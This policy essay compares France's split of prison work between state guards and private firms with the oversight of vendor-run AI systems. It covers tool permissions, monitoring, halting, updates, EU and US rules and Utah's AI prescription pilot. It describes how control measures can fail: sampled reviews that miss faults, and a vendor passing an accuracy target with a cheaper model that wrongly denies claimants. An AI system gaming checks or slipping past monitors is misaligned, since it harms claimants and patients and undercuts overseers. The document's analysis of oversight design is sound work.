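# Private operation, public oversight: what France's part-privatised prisons suggest for AI systems run by vendors

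## How France divides the running of a prison

Most prisoners in France live in prisons where the state and private firms divide the work. The firms cook the meals, wash the linen, maintain the building and organise work for the prisoners. The state commands the prison, guards it and keeps the legal record of who is inside and on what authority. The French call this delegated management (*gestion déléguée*) or mixed management, and it goes back to a law of 22 June 1987.

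The arrangement is one country's answer to the question of whether the state can keep control of safety when a company runs a public service. Public agencies that use AI systems now face the same question, because the company that supplies a system often runs it too. The answer depends largely on whether keeping control means employing the guards or inspecting a company that employs them. In 1986 the French government planned to use private guards and inspect their work, but it ended up keeping state guards.

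### From contractors to a compromise

France had used private contractors in its prisons before. For much of the nineteenth century, the central prisons for adults ran under the *entreprise générale*, in which the state paid a contractor a daily rate for each prisoner. In return, the contractor supplied food, bedding, clothing, heating, light, medicine and burial, and had to find the prisoners work, according to Defranoux's *La gestion déléguée des établissements pénitentiaires* (2013), a dissertation for the national school that trains prison staff. Guarding was not part of the contract. Rivet's *Privatization as bureaucratization* (2024), which draws on three months of observation and more than 110 interviews, adds that contractors made their money mainly from the prisoners' labour, for which they paid about a fifth of the ordinary cost. Opponents complained that the system left prisoners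 at the mercy of businessmen who cared mostly about profit, and the Third Republic abolished it at the end of the century.

Minors came under a different system. A law of 1850 allowed private individuals to found and direct penal colonies for young offenders. The government approved each director, each colony had a supervisory council, and the chief public prosecutor had to visit once a year. Beyond this oversight, the private founder did everything. The colonies lost ground to public institutions and disappeared after the First World War. Defranoux warns against treating the plan of 1986 as a continuation of either experiment, which is fair because the plan responded to a new emergency.

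The emergency was overcrowding. In *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif au fonctionnement des établissements pénitentiaires*, the Senate law committee's report, Rudloff (1986) counted more than 50,000 people in prisons with a theoretical capacity of 32,500. About 10,000 of those places were in buildings so decayed that they needed replacing. Officials forecast 68,700 prisoners by the end of 1990. The justice minister, Albin Chalandon, wanted 40,000 new places within three years, although recent construction had added only about 500 a year.

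As minister for public works in the 1970s, Chalandon had brought in private firms to make up France's shortage of motorways. Akrich and Callon (2004), in *L'intrusion des prisons privées dans le monde carcéral français*, describe him turning to the same remedy for prisons. Under the first article of his bill, the *Projet de loi relatif au fonctionnement des établissements pénitentiaires* (1986), the state could entrust a firm with designing, building, financing and running a prison, and also with "la garde et la détention", the guarding and holding of the prisoners. The contractor would recruit the staff, including guards and managers, and the state would approve each employee for a term of five years. Only the registry (*greffe*), which keeps the legal file on each prisoner, would stay under a state official.

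Under the bill as written, firms would have run the prisons entirely, including their management. It required only that the people in charge hold qualifications equivalent to those of their counterparts in state prisons. According to a note in Akrich and Callon's chapter, management and the registry were to stay public from the start, but the text of the bill does not support this.

The proposal met opposition from the right as well as the left, and the Senate debates were heated. Many critics thought a profit-seeking firm would obviously put ethics and public service last. The Conseil d'État, which advises French governments on their bills, had already raised a legal objection. On 13 November 1986 it gave its opinion that only the state could direct a prison or guard and detain its inmates. These tasks belonged to the state's sovereignty, so constitutional principles forbade handing them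 over. Six days later the government tabled the bill with private guarding still in it.

Several constitutional lawyers thought the Conseil d'État was wrong. They argued, as Defranoux sets out, that courts exercise a sovereign power when they sentence someone to prison, while the prison service only carries out the sentence. They cited three decisions of the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French statutes, which on their reading treated carrying out a sentence as a kind of administration. On this view, a firm could guard prisoners for the state without taking over any of its sovereignty. Louis Favoreu, a leading constitutional scholar, saw no serious constitutional argument against the bill.

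The government still gave way. By the time of Rudloff's second report, *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif au service public pénitentiaire* (1987), ministers had put forward new proposals that removed direction and guarding from the plan, and the Senate had passed a much smaller text. Defranoux attributes the retreat to political pressure and to fear that the Constitutional Council would strike the law down. *État de droit, État gestionnaire* (Salle, 2006) describes an ambition of total privatisation reduced to "a seemingly superficial transfer". Because private guarding never became law, the Constitutional Council never had to rule on whether it was constitutional. Respectable lawyers disagreed about which functions had to stay public, and politicians settled the French list under pressure, though that does not mean they chose wrongly.

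### What the state keeps and what firms do

The law of 1987 let firms take on prison functions "other than" direction, registry and guarding, provided the state authorised them under a decree. The prison administration's report for that year, which Criminocorpus (2013) has put online, accordingly describes private firms as helping to run prisons only in certain respects. In 2009 Parliament reworded the rule to make the three functions a duty of the prison administration. The change is small but useful because it settles who must do this work, as well as excluding firms from it. The Prison Code, which the government published in the Journal officiel as *Ordonnance no 2022-478 du 30 mars 2022*, kept the 2009 version when it replaced the 1987 law on 1 May 2022. Under article L. 111-3, the prison administration carries out direction, guarding and registry, and public or private bodies may be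 given the rest.

Lawyers call the three functions sovereign (*régaliennes*), and all three involve coercion. The director decides how the prison uses its power over the people in it. The code allows a special class of prison to have its own board and budget, but even there the director alone is responsible, under the minister, for discipline and public order. Guards apply the prison's power physically, and the code now counts them among the forces through which the state ensures internal security. In 1987 the Senate's law committee wanted that description removed from the bill because, it insisted, only the police, the gendarmerie and the armed forces kept the public safe.

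The registry's work is paperwork, but it keeps the documents that make a detention lawful. A prison officer who holds anyone without a judgment or warrant, and without the formal act of committal, commits the offence of arbitrary detention. Perhaps that is why even the bill of 1986 left the registry with a state official.

Outside the three, the law permits more delegation than the administration has used. Defranoux (2013) describes the division as having three parts.

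| Who does the work | Functions |
|---|---|
| Firms, under contract | Maintenance, cleaning, catering, laundry, canteen (the prisoners' shop), transport, reception of visiting families, prisoners' work, vocational training |
| Public staff, though outside the three sovereign functions | General administration, rehabilitation, teaching (the education ministry), health care (public hospitals) |
| The prison administration, by law | Direction, guarding, registry |

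Some tasks have moved between the first two rows. Firms provided health care in the earliest part-private prisons, until the state transferred it to public hospitals. The reception of families moved the other way, first passing to a firm in 2010. The scope of private provision also differs from one prison to the next. In March 2018 the justice ministry replied to *Privatisation dans les prisons*, a written question from Mélenchon, a left-wing member of parliament. It said it had stopped delegating catering, laundry and similar services at the high-security prison in Arles, and had decided to run a new prison in French Polynesia itself.

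The bottom row has not changed since 1987, but private companies are more involved in it than the table suggests. Guards increasingly work with electronic security equipment, and private companies have the expertise behind it. Defranoux points out that the administration has to contract with these companies to guard prisons well. The person who decides and acts is still a state employee, as the law requires.

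### Contracts, firms and scale

"Delegated management" is a slightly misleading name. In French administrative law, a firm to which the state delegates a public service earns an income that depends substantially on how the service performs, and that often comes from the people who use it. Prison contractors receive all their payment from the state and run only some functions of the service. They sign ordinary public procurement contracts, and "outsourcing" would be the stricter legal term.

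Rivet's *Former l'État par sa privatisation*, the summary of a doctoral thesis, describes two main forms of these contracts. In one, the service contract, the state owns the prison and pays a firm to provide a set of services there. The administration's national headquarters signs each contract, which covers a group of prisons. The first service contracts, from 1989, ran for ten years, and the next generation ran for eight.

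In a public-private partnership the firm also designs, builds and finances the prison, and the state becomes its tenant for about thirty years. The guards still work for the state, as they do when a firm only provides services. The earliest partnerships, from 2006, combined a lease with maintenance and cleaning and left the other services to a separate contract, so the administration had to deal with both a landlord and a service firm. From 2008 a single contract could cover everything from design to meals. The ministry's reply to Mélenchon lists six partnerships covering fourteen prisons, which together held more than a tenth of all prisoners. By then the ministry had decided not to use partnerships for its next building programme of 15,000 places.

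Chalandon's building programme was planned at 25,000 places and produced about 13,000, in 25 prisons. The administration put 21 of them under delegated management and ran the other four itself to compare the two arrangements, which proved difficult. Four groups of companies each took a quarter of the country, with Dumez in the east, Lyonnaise des Eaux in the north, GTM in the south and Sodexho in the west. The market has stayed small. Rivet names Gepsa, Idex and Sodexo as the three historical leaders, with Bouygues and Eiffage active in construction and investment, and Elior, Eurest and Onet in catering or cleaning.

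Delegated management began as an emergency measure and is now the normal way to run a French prison. In November 2013 it covered 53 prisons and about half of the country's prison places. By 2023 prisons under delegated management held more than 70% of French prisoners. The first figure is a share of places and the second a share of prisoners, so together they show growth but do not measure it exactly. France uses companies in far more of its prisons than England or Australia does, but gives them less to do in each. In England, private prisons, which are operated entirely by companies, held 17.2% of prisoners in 2018. The Australian share was 18.4%.

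### One delivery to a workshop

A part-private prison has two chains of command, both under the prison director. The firm's employees answer to the head of the private unit, whom the firm appoints, while the public staff answer to the director. The firm as a whole is also subordinate to the director. Since 2010 the administration has avoided calling the firm's local manager a "site director", to prevent confusion about who is in charge. Such confusion seems to have been rare. When university researchers studied relations between the two workforces in 1996, staff on both sides and at every level recognised the prison director as the one person in charge. The prison service's code of ethics also covers contractors' employees, according to the rules reprinted by ENAP (2025), the prison-staff school.

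Suppose a lorry arrives with cardboard for a workshop where prisoners pack goods. Handling the delivery involves jobs that exist in French prisons.

The foreman of the firm that runs the workshop is waiting for the cardboard. Without it, the prisoners sit idle and an order goes out late. The foreman can ring the supplier and reorganise the morning's work, but has no authority to open the gate.

A state-employed guard at the gate checks the lorry's driver and load. The guard can keep the lorry outside until the check is done, and refuses it entry if something looks wrong. Other state guards are on duty where the prisoners work. In 1986, Rudloff listed the supervision of prison labour among guards' ordinary duties, alongside custody and discipline.

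The director is probably not nearby, but the guard is applying the director's rules about what may enter and when. If the foreman protests that the checks are ruining the day's production, the director decides whether anything should change.

The fourth person is the controller, a public official who works under the director and checks whether the firm delivers what its contract promises. The controller is not responsible for safety and does not search the lorry. If the workshop falls short of the contract, the controller may impose a financial penalty, but will presumably first want to know whether the firm or the queue at the gate was to blame. Rivet found that controllers also help firms get their work done despite the obstacles that the guards' security measures create. The same controller may therefore have to treat a late lorry both as a possible breach of contract and as a problem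 to help resolve. Such delays are an ongoing source of friction between workshops and guards.

The guard and the controller are both public servants who watch a private firm at work. The guard deals with immediate danger and can stop an activity while it is going on, whereas the controller deals with the firm's performance over weeks or months and usually imposes financial penalties. Rivet saw controllers penalise contractors for faults that included repairing locks late. Such a penalty may well make the firm quicker next time, but somebody still has to watch the door until the lock is repaired.

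French administrative law would have given the state contract control in any case. An authority that hands part of a public service to a firm remains responsible for the service, and as Defranoux puts it, there can be no delegation without control, though the prison administration took years to build a form of control that firms had to take seriously. The law would not have guaranteed state guards, however, and Chalandon's 1986 bill shows how French prisons would have been run without them. The state would have permanently checked how the contractor carried out its obligations, and some of the contractor's acts would have needed advance approval. Officials could have withdrawn an employee's licence to work and annulled any decision that gravely infringed a prisoner's rights. If public order was threatened and the contractor failed to cope, the state could have taken over at the contractor's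 expense and stayed for up to ten days after calm returned.

That is more power than many regulators have, though the Senate's law committee, which accepted the principle of the reform, still wanted stronger public control. But nearly all of these are powers over a firm whose own employees hold the keys. Officials can annul a decision only after they hear about it, and they can take over a prison only if they know it is in trouble and have people to send. Under the 1987 settlement, the state can inspect the contractor and also has its own guards inside every prison, who can stop a delivery without consulting the firm or its contract.

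## What a vendor runs and what a government can keep in an AI deployment

A French prison guard can stop a delivery by keeping the gate shut, but a government needs access as well as authority to stop an AI system. Part of the system usually runs on a vendor's computers, where the government has no staff, and part runs in software that a public employee could switch off in seconds. An agency that wants to keep safety under public control has to know which functions each part performs.

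Suppose a benefits office uses an AI model to process claims. The model reads each claim, looks up the claimant's file, drafts a decision and passes the draft to a caseworker. The model consists of *weights*, the billions of numbers that its training produced, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. An ordinary computer program, called the application, sends text to the model and acts on its output. The program's settings, or configuration, determine how much the model can do.

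### Ten functions and the access they need

| Function | Who can do it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Anyone with a copy of the model and the machines to run it | Weights |
| Model updates | The host installs them; the developer usually makes them | Weights |
| System instructions | Whoever runs the application | Configuration |
| Tool permissions | Whoever owns the databases and other systems the model can use | Configuration |
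| Live monitoring | Vendor, agency or an outside firm | Outputs as they appear, and preferably a record of the model's actions |
| Human approval | Anyone for whom the application makes the model wait | Outputs, and a setting that holds each action back |
| Logs | The host and the operator of the application each keep their own | Logs |
| Incident reporting | Whoever notices the problem | Outputs to report it, logs to explain it |
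| Testing before and after launch | Anyone who can send in test cases | Outputs; weights for a study of the model's inner workings |
| Power to halt | The host can shut the model down; the agency can disconnect from it | Control of the machines or of the connection |

Tool permissions give an agency the most control for the least expertise. A tool is any other system the model can operate, such as the office's database of claimants. The office owns the database, so its staff decide what the model's account can do there. If the account can read files but not order payments, the model cannot order one, however badly a new version behaves. System instructions, the standing text that describes the model's task and its limits, are a weaker control because models usually follow them but nothing forces them to. An office that forbids payments only in the instructions is relying on the model to follow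 them.

Updates are harder for an agency to control. Tests before launch show how one version of the model handles the office's claims, but once the vendor replaces that version, the results describe a system no longer in use. The office can repeat the tests without much difficulty by sending in old claims and comparing the drafts with what its caseworkers decided. But it has to know that the model has changed, and it needs the old version to stay available while it tests the new one. Both depend on the vendor unless the office runs the model itself.

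Logs can be divided in the same way. The application's logs record the model's input, its output and what happened next. The host's logs may also show which version of the model was used and whether one of the vendor's filters interfered. If the office wrongly refuses someone benefits, it can work out what happened from the application's logs, but it may need the host's logs to find out why.

Human approval requires very little access, since the caseworker needs only the claim and the draft. It does require time, and a caseworker who has to clear 300 drafts by evening is a weak safeguard. The technology doesn't require the approver to be a public employee, and the vendor's staff could do the job from the same screen. The same is true of live monitoring, although a monitor without the power to stop the system can only alert someone who has it.

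An agency can stop using a model immediately by disconnecting from it, but the model keeps running for the vendor's other customers. Only the host can shut it down altogether. Neither step recalls letters that have already gone out, and in both cases the agency will need another way to handle claims the next day.

Permissions, monitoring, approval and the power to halt are live safeguards that act while the system runs, as guards do in a prison. Testing, incident reports and log reviews are closer to the French controller's checks on a contractor. A government can have many of these checks but almost no live safeguards.

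### Three places to run the model

In the most common arrangement, the vendor hosts the model and the agency uses it over the internet. The vendor holds the weights, decides when to introduce new versions and retire old ones, and keeps the hosting logs. The agency gets the model's outputs and anything else the contract requires the vendor to provide.

The vendor's model can also run inside a government cloud, meaning data centres that a cloud company keeps apart from its commercial ones and runs to government security standards. The agency's data stays inside, and the agency can usually keep more of the logs and decide who connects. The vendor still keeps the weights secret and delivers updates as finished products, though the agency may have more say over their timing. The cloud company operates the machines and may not be the model's vendor, so a contract with the vendor alone does not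 settle who can turn them off.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An agency that runs one of these open-weight models on its own machines can perform all ten functions itself. It can keep a single version for years, and no vendor can withdraw it. It also has to do all the work, including installing security patches, building the filters that a vendor would have supplied, and employing people who notice when something looks odd. An agency without such people will probably hire a contractor to run the model. That contractor is also a vendor, but the agency can replace it and keep the model.

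The choice between the three mostly affects updates and the host's logs, and matters much less for the live safeguards. Wherever the model runs, a benefits office that runs the application can restrict the model's account, hold drafts for a caseworker and cut the connection. If the office buys a finished product instead, the vendor writes the instructions and manages the approval queue, even if the model runs in a government data centre. For an agency that wants to keep the equivalent of guarding, running the application therefore matters more than holding the weights.

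### What European and American rules assign to each side

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority. The benefits office would be a deployer and its vendor a provider. The heaviest duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, including decisions about who receives public benefits.

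Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they are under its control, but with a hosted service the vendor will control many of them.

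An agency that builds its own high-risk system around an open-weight model may become the system's provider as well as its deployer, with the duties of both.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing. The division of work between provider and deployer is the same on either timetable.

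In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards, train the staff who work with it and ensure suitable human oversight. It must stop using a system that does not meet these minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. An agency without access to the model can test it from outside, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers.

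Under M-25-22, the memorandum on purchasing, an agency's contract should let it monitor and evaluate the system throughout its life and move its data and models elsewhere. The contract should also require the vendor to notify the agency before adding new AI features, and bar the vendor from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's consent. An agency that uses a hosted service lacks much of this access by default and can obtain it only by bargaining.

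These rules make the public body responsible for oversight, but they do not require public employees to do it, whereas French law reserves guarding for public employees. A European deployer has to appoint competent overseers and could apparently hire them from a contractor. American procurement rules keep "inherently governmental" functions away from contractors, but the two memoranda do not classify AI oversight as one of them.

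### Utah's AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how the vendor and the government divide the functions when the vendor runs the finished product. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments through an app, with no visit to a doctor. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adults pay from $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

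Utah regulates Nolla's private service but is not its customer, so there is no deploying agency. Practising medicine in Utah ordinarily requires a licence, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for a limited time to learn from the result, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. This arrangement resembles the French bill of 1986, with its private guards and public inspectors, more than the settlement of 1987. Utah keeps an even greater distance than that bill would have, because under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), the state bears no responsibility for losses that arise from what a company does in the programme.

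Utah's strongest safeguard now in force is a limit on what the system may prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the permitted drugs, all low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin and clindamycin. The system may not prescribe anything taken by mouth, and it must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. The state approved these limits, but Nolla operates the software that enforces them.

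Physicians review the system's prescriptions in three stages, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician reviews only a sample, plus cases in which something has gone wrong. Accounts differ on how often physicians review cases in the later stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The company and the state describe weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly sample of 10% in the third.

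These stages change the physician's function. In the first, a physician can stop a prescription, as a guard can stop a lorry. In the second, a patient may have used a cream for a week before any physician looks at the case. In the third, about nine prescriptions in ten get no review unless a problem comes to light. If a fault affected ten prescriptions in a month, a random 10% sample would include at least one of them about 65% of the time, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the fault. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, warned in its May *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) about earlier pilots with the same design that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That may be acceptable for mild acne, and the state says it demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm.

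To move from one stage to the next, Nolla needs the state's written approval and must show 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, with no serious adverse events. These tests are not very demanding. The company reported more than 96% agreement before the pilot began, and an absence of serious events among 100 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Who employs the physicians, and who can stop the system

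The agreement rate depends on the physicians' judgement, so it matters who pays them. In the pilots where an AI only renews existing prescriptions, each company employs the physician whose name appears on the prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. For Nolla, it is less clear who pays the reviewers. The office calls the two first-stage reviewers "independent" but doesn't say of whom. The company says the two physicians "independently review" each prescription, which may mean only that neither relies on the other.

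Other evidence makes it very probable that Nolla employs or pays at least some of the reviewers. ASCO AI in Oncology identifies Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, as part of the physician team that oversees the pilot. Fadul told the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL that patients who do not improve go to "one of our clinicians" (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The state's description of the pilot does not give any public employee a reviewing role.

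The physicians' approval still has some value, because each prescription goes out under a physician's own licence, and a physician who approves bad ones can lose it. Much like the physicians, the private guards in Chalandon's bill would have been paid by a company but answerable to the state for their professional conduct, since the state could have withdrawn its approval of them.

Several people can stop an individual prescription. Either physician can refuse it in the first stage, and a patient can ask for a human physician at any time. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has the power to end the whole pilot. Under the law that took effect in May 2026, it may terminate an agreement "at any time and for any reason", but somebody at the company would still have to switch the system off. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office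 of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), written for an earlier pilot that renews prescriptions, the company loses the protection of the waiver once the office gives notice. If it carried on, it would be breaking the ordinary rules and the state could pursue it. The threat of penalties would probably make the company switch the system off, though not as quickly as a public employee with access to the switch could.

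Federal regulators may also have authority over Nolla's system. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board has the relevant expertise but cannot stop a pilot. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They objected that the state had not consulted them before the system went live, News From The States reported. Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. Physician review of every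 renewal made the refusal reasonable, but that reason no longer applies once a pilot leaves its first stage.

The board has gained some influence since then. It now has a working group that examines proposals before approval, and its members helped develop the Nolla pilot. The state has also tightened Doctronic's terms. To leave the first stage, Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, and the state has removed two drugs from the permitted list.

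The company must report any severe adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and the system must then go back to full human review. The company also files monthly reports. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told KSL that these contain "things like the number of patients that they've served" and any outcomes observed. The law requires the office to audit each pilot regularly, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, these audits are based on the reporting that each agreement prescribes. Outside auditors, who are more independent, examine anonymised decision logs and test the system's limits. Between audits, the office would normally learn of a dangerous prescription from the company that issued it or from a patient who complained.

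## The case for private operation under public guard

The best argument for the French arrangement is that the state should buy the work it can specify and check, because a firm will usually do it more cheaply, and keep the rest in public hands. Utah's officials, for example, could list the acne creams Nolla's system may prescribe, and an auditor can compare the prescriptions with that list. The officials could hardly have specified how carefully a physician should read the fortieth questionnaire of an evening. This argument depends only on what a contract can cover, so it avoids the dispute over sovereignty that divided French lawyers in 1986.

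### Savings the contractor keeps and harm it does not bear

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) puts the argument into mathematical form, with prisons as its main case. In the model, a government and a manager sign a fixed-price contract for a basic service. The contract is incomplete because nobody can foresee and describe every situation, so the manager can look for changes that it neither requires nor forbids. Some make the service cheaper but worse, such as hiring fewer guards, and others improve it at some expense. Both sides can see the effect on quality, but neither could prove it to a court, so the contract cannot include rewards or penalties for it.

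The outcome depends on who holds the *residual control rights*, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In a private prison the contractor holds them and can cut costs without the government's approval. Because the price is fixed, the contractor keeps the whole saving, while the government bears the resulting fall in quality. But the contractor earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay more for it. Hart and colleagues assume that the two then split the gain equally.

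In a public prison, the manager is an employee who needs permission for either kind of change. The government weighs the harm before it agrees to a saving, so the manager has no reason to pursue cuts that do more damage than they are worth. But the manager gains little from a good idea, especially if the government could carry it out with a different manager.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose *e* units of cost-cutting effort save 20√*e* and do harm worth 12√*e*, and each unit costs the manager 1. Society's net gain is the saving minus the harm and the cost of effort, or 8√*e* − *e*. It is largest at *e* = 16, where it equals 16.

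The contractor ignores the harm and maximises 20√*e* − *e*. One more unit of effort adds about 10/√*e* to the saving and costs 1, so the contractor continues until *e* = 100. The contractor is then 100 better off, but the government has suffered harm of 120, so society is 20 worse off than if nobody had looked for savings.

Now suppose the government could obtain half the value of a public manager's ideas by hiring a replacement. The two then bargain only over the other half and split it equally, so the manager receives a quarter of the net gain. The manager maximises 2√*e* − *e*, chooses *e* = 1 and leaves society 7 better off. That level of *e* is far too low, but the manager does less damage than the contractor.

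If the contract covers quality well enough to reduce the harm to 2√*e*, the ranking reverses.

| Harm left outside the contract | Who decides | Effort | Saving | Harm | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12√*e* | Contractor | 100 | 200 | 120 | −20 |
| 12√*e* | Public manager | 1 | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| 12√*e* | Best possible | 16 | 80 | 48 | 16 |
| 2√*e* | Contractor | 100 | 200 | 20 | 80 |
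| 2√*e* | Public manager | about 5 | 45 | 4.5 | about 35 |
| 2√*e* | Best possible | 81 | 180 | 18 | 81 |

With these curves, the contractor is the better choice as long as the harm stays below about 43% of the saving. Hart and colleagues assume that harm grows at least in proportion to effort, whereas in this example it grows more slowly. This doesn't affect the comparison, because the net gain still has a single peak.

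The contractor will work harder to find improvements, because it keeps half their value while the public manager in the example keeps only a quarter. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less in their model, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision is clearly better only if the harm outside the contract is nearly as large as the saving, and either improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason to make them as a contractor has.

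Hart and colleagues assume that public managers have weak incentives because they are easier to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead traces the weakness to public managers' lack of control, combined with governments' greater willingness to cover overspending by public bodies than by private ones. On either account, public managers search less hard for savings, and the case for a public guard depends on that part of the model.

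### Meals and the use of force

American prison standards show where contracts work and where they fail. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions when Hart and colleagues wrote. Its food standards covered the number of meals, the calories, the hours between meals and how kitchens store food. An inspector can check most of this by reading the menu and timing the meals. On force, the association allowed guards to act in self-defence, to protect people or property and to prevent escapes, but "only as a last resort". No contract clause can settle in advance whether a guard in a fight had another option.

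Guards are also where a contractor has most to save. Labour made up about two-thirds of the cost of imprisonment, and Hart and colleagues attribute most of private prisons' cost advantage, perhaps 10% per prisoner, to cheaper guards. A 1990 contract for a private prison in Nashville required only a quarter of the security staff to have a year's experience when the prison opened. The contractor could have filled the other posts with beginners, who cost less and may be quicker to use force when they shouldn't. France's division rules out this saving, which limits what the country could expect to gain from delegated management. (Whether it has saved anything is a question for the French evidence.)

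Two American cases fit the model, though they are too few to test it. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months in the 1990s, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51. It also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6 at the public prisons. The state still rated all three prisons highly. It gave the gap little weight because the prisons may have counted incidents differently.

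In New Jersey, the company Esmor won a contract to run an immigration detention centre with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired former warehouse guards, as the contract allowed, but gave them less training than the contract required. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should not privatise maximum-security prisons as long as limiting force against prisoners is an important aim. They do not consider splitting a prison's tasks between the state and private firms, as France does. Their model has one manager and one facility, which is either public or private. To apply it to a prison with private kitchens and public guards, one has to treat each task separately and assume that cutting costs in one harms only that task. This assumption is reasonable for meals up to a point, but bad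 food can start a riot that the guards have to deal with.

Their discussion of the police and the army adds a reason to employ the guards directly. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him or her at once. If a company owned the army, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. Public employment lets the state act on suspicion, although generals do still sometimes stage coups. A French prison guard can likewise act on suspicion by keeping a lorry outside the gate.

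### Dividing the work of a benefits office

The benefits office that uses an AI model to draft decisions can specify much of what it buys. It can set a price, a maximum time for processing a claim, a minimum uptime, and a period for which the vendor must keep logs. It can score a sample of scanned forms to check how accurately the system reads them. The vendor should be free to look for cheaper ways to provide these parts of the service, because the office will notice if they get worse.

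Suppose the contract also requires the model's drafts to match caseworkers' decisions in 97% of a sample of claims. The vendor switches to a smaller model that costs half as much to run. It handles ordinary claims equally well but often gets unusual ones wrong, such as a claim from someone with two part-time jobs in different countries. Because few such claims appear in the sample, the vendor meets the target and keeps the savings without breaching the contract, while some claimants wrongly lose their benefits.

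The public side should therefore keep the live safeguards, which are the model's permissions, the monitoring, the approval of refusals and the power to halt the system. A contract can require a person to approve every refusal, but it can't easily ensure that the person considers each one carefully. A vendor that employed the approvers could save money by giving each of them more drafts to review per hour.

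Hart and colleagues' economic model implies that the office should also control updates. In their model, a public manager differs from a contractor in needing permission to make changes, so a vendor that needs the office's consent before it updates its AI model is much like a public manager. But Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see quality fall even when it cannot prove it, and an office using a hosted AI model can see this only if it tests each new version.

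The vendor and the office can share testing and logging. The vendor can build the testing tools and store the records, but the office should choose the test cases and keep them secret, because a vendor that knows them can tune the model to pass. Public staff should also decide whether a strange log entry is an incident.

### What companies and governments have proposed

The most detailed recent proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that develop the most capable models, rather than agencies that use those models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out principles for American legislation. Amodei calls for "risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators", a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of frontier development generally.

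Under Amodei's proposals, the outside auditor could be a federal agency or a government-licensed private organisation (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Auditors would simulate cyberattacks to test whether a company can protect its models' weights from theft. The government would also block the development of models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

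Embedded evaluators would work inside the company with "employee-like access". Amodei had proposed them two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Anthropic has since begun working with some voluntarily. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

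Such an evaluator would work on site, as a French guard does, but Deutscher describes the job as verifying the company's safety practices, which is closer to a controller's work. Similarly, the Nashville contract in the United States placed three government employees permanently in the prison to monitor the contractor's performance and review disciplinary reports. Immigration officials also worked inside Esmor's centre in New Jersey, but Esmor told its guards not to share information with them. Months before the riot, it encouraged the immigration service to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre. An evaluator won't find out much, whatever the formal terms of access, if the company can withhold information or have the evaluator moved elsewhere.

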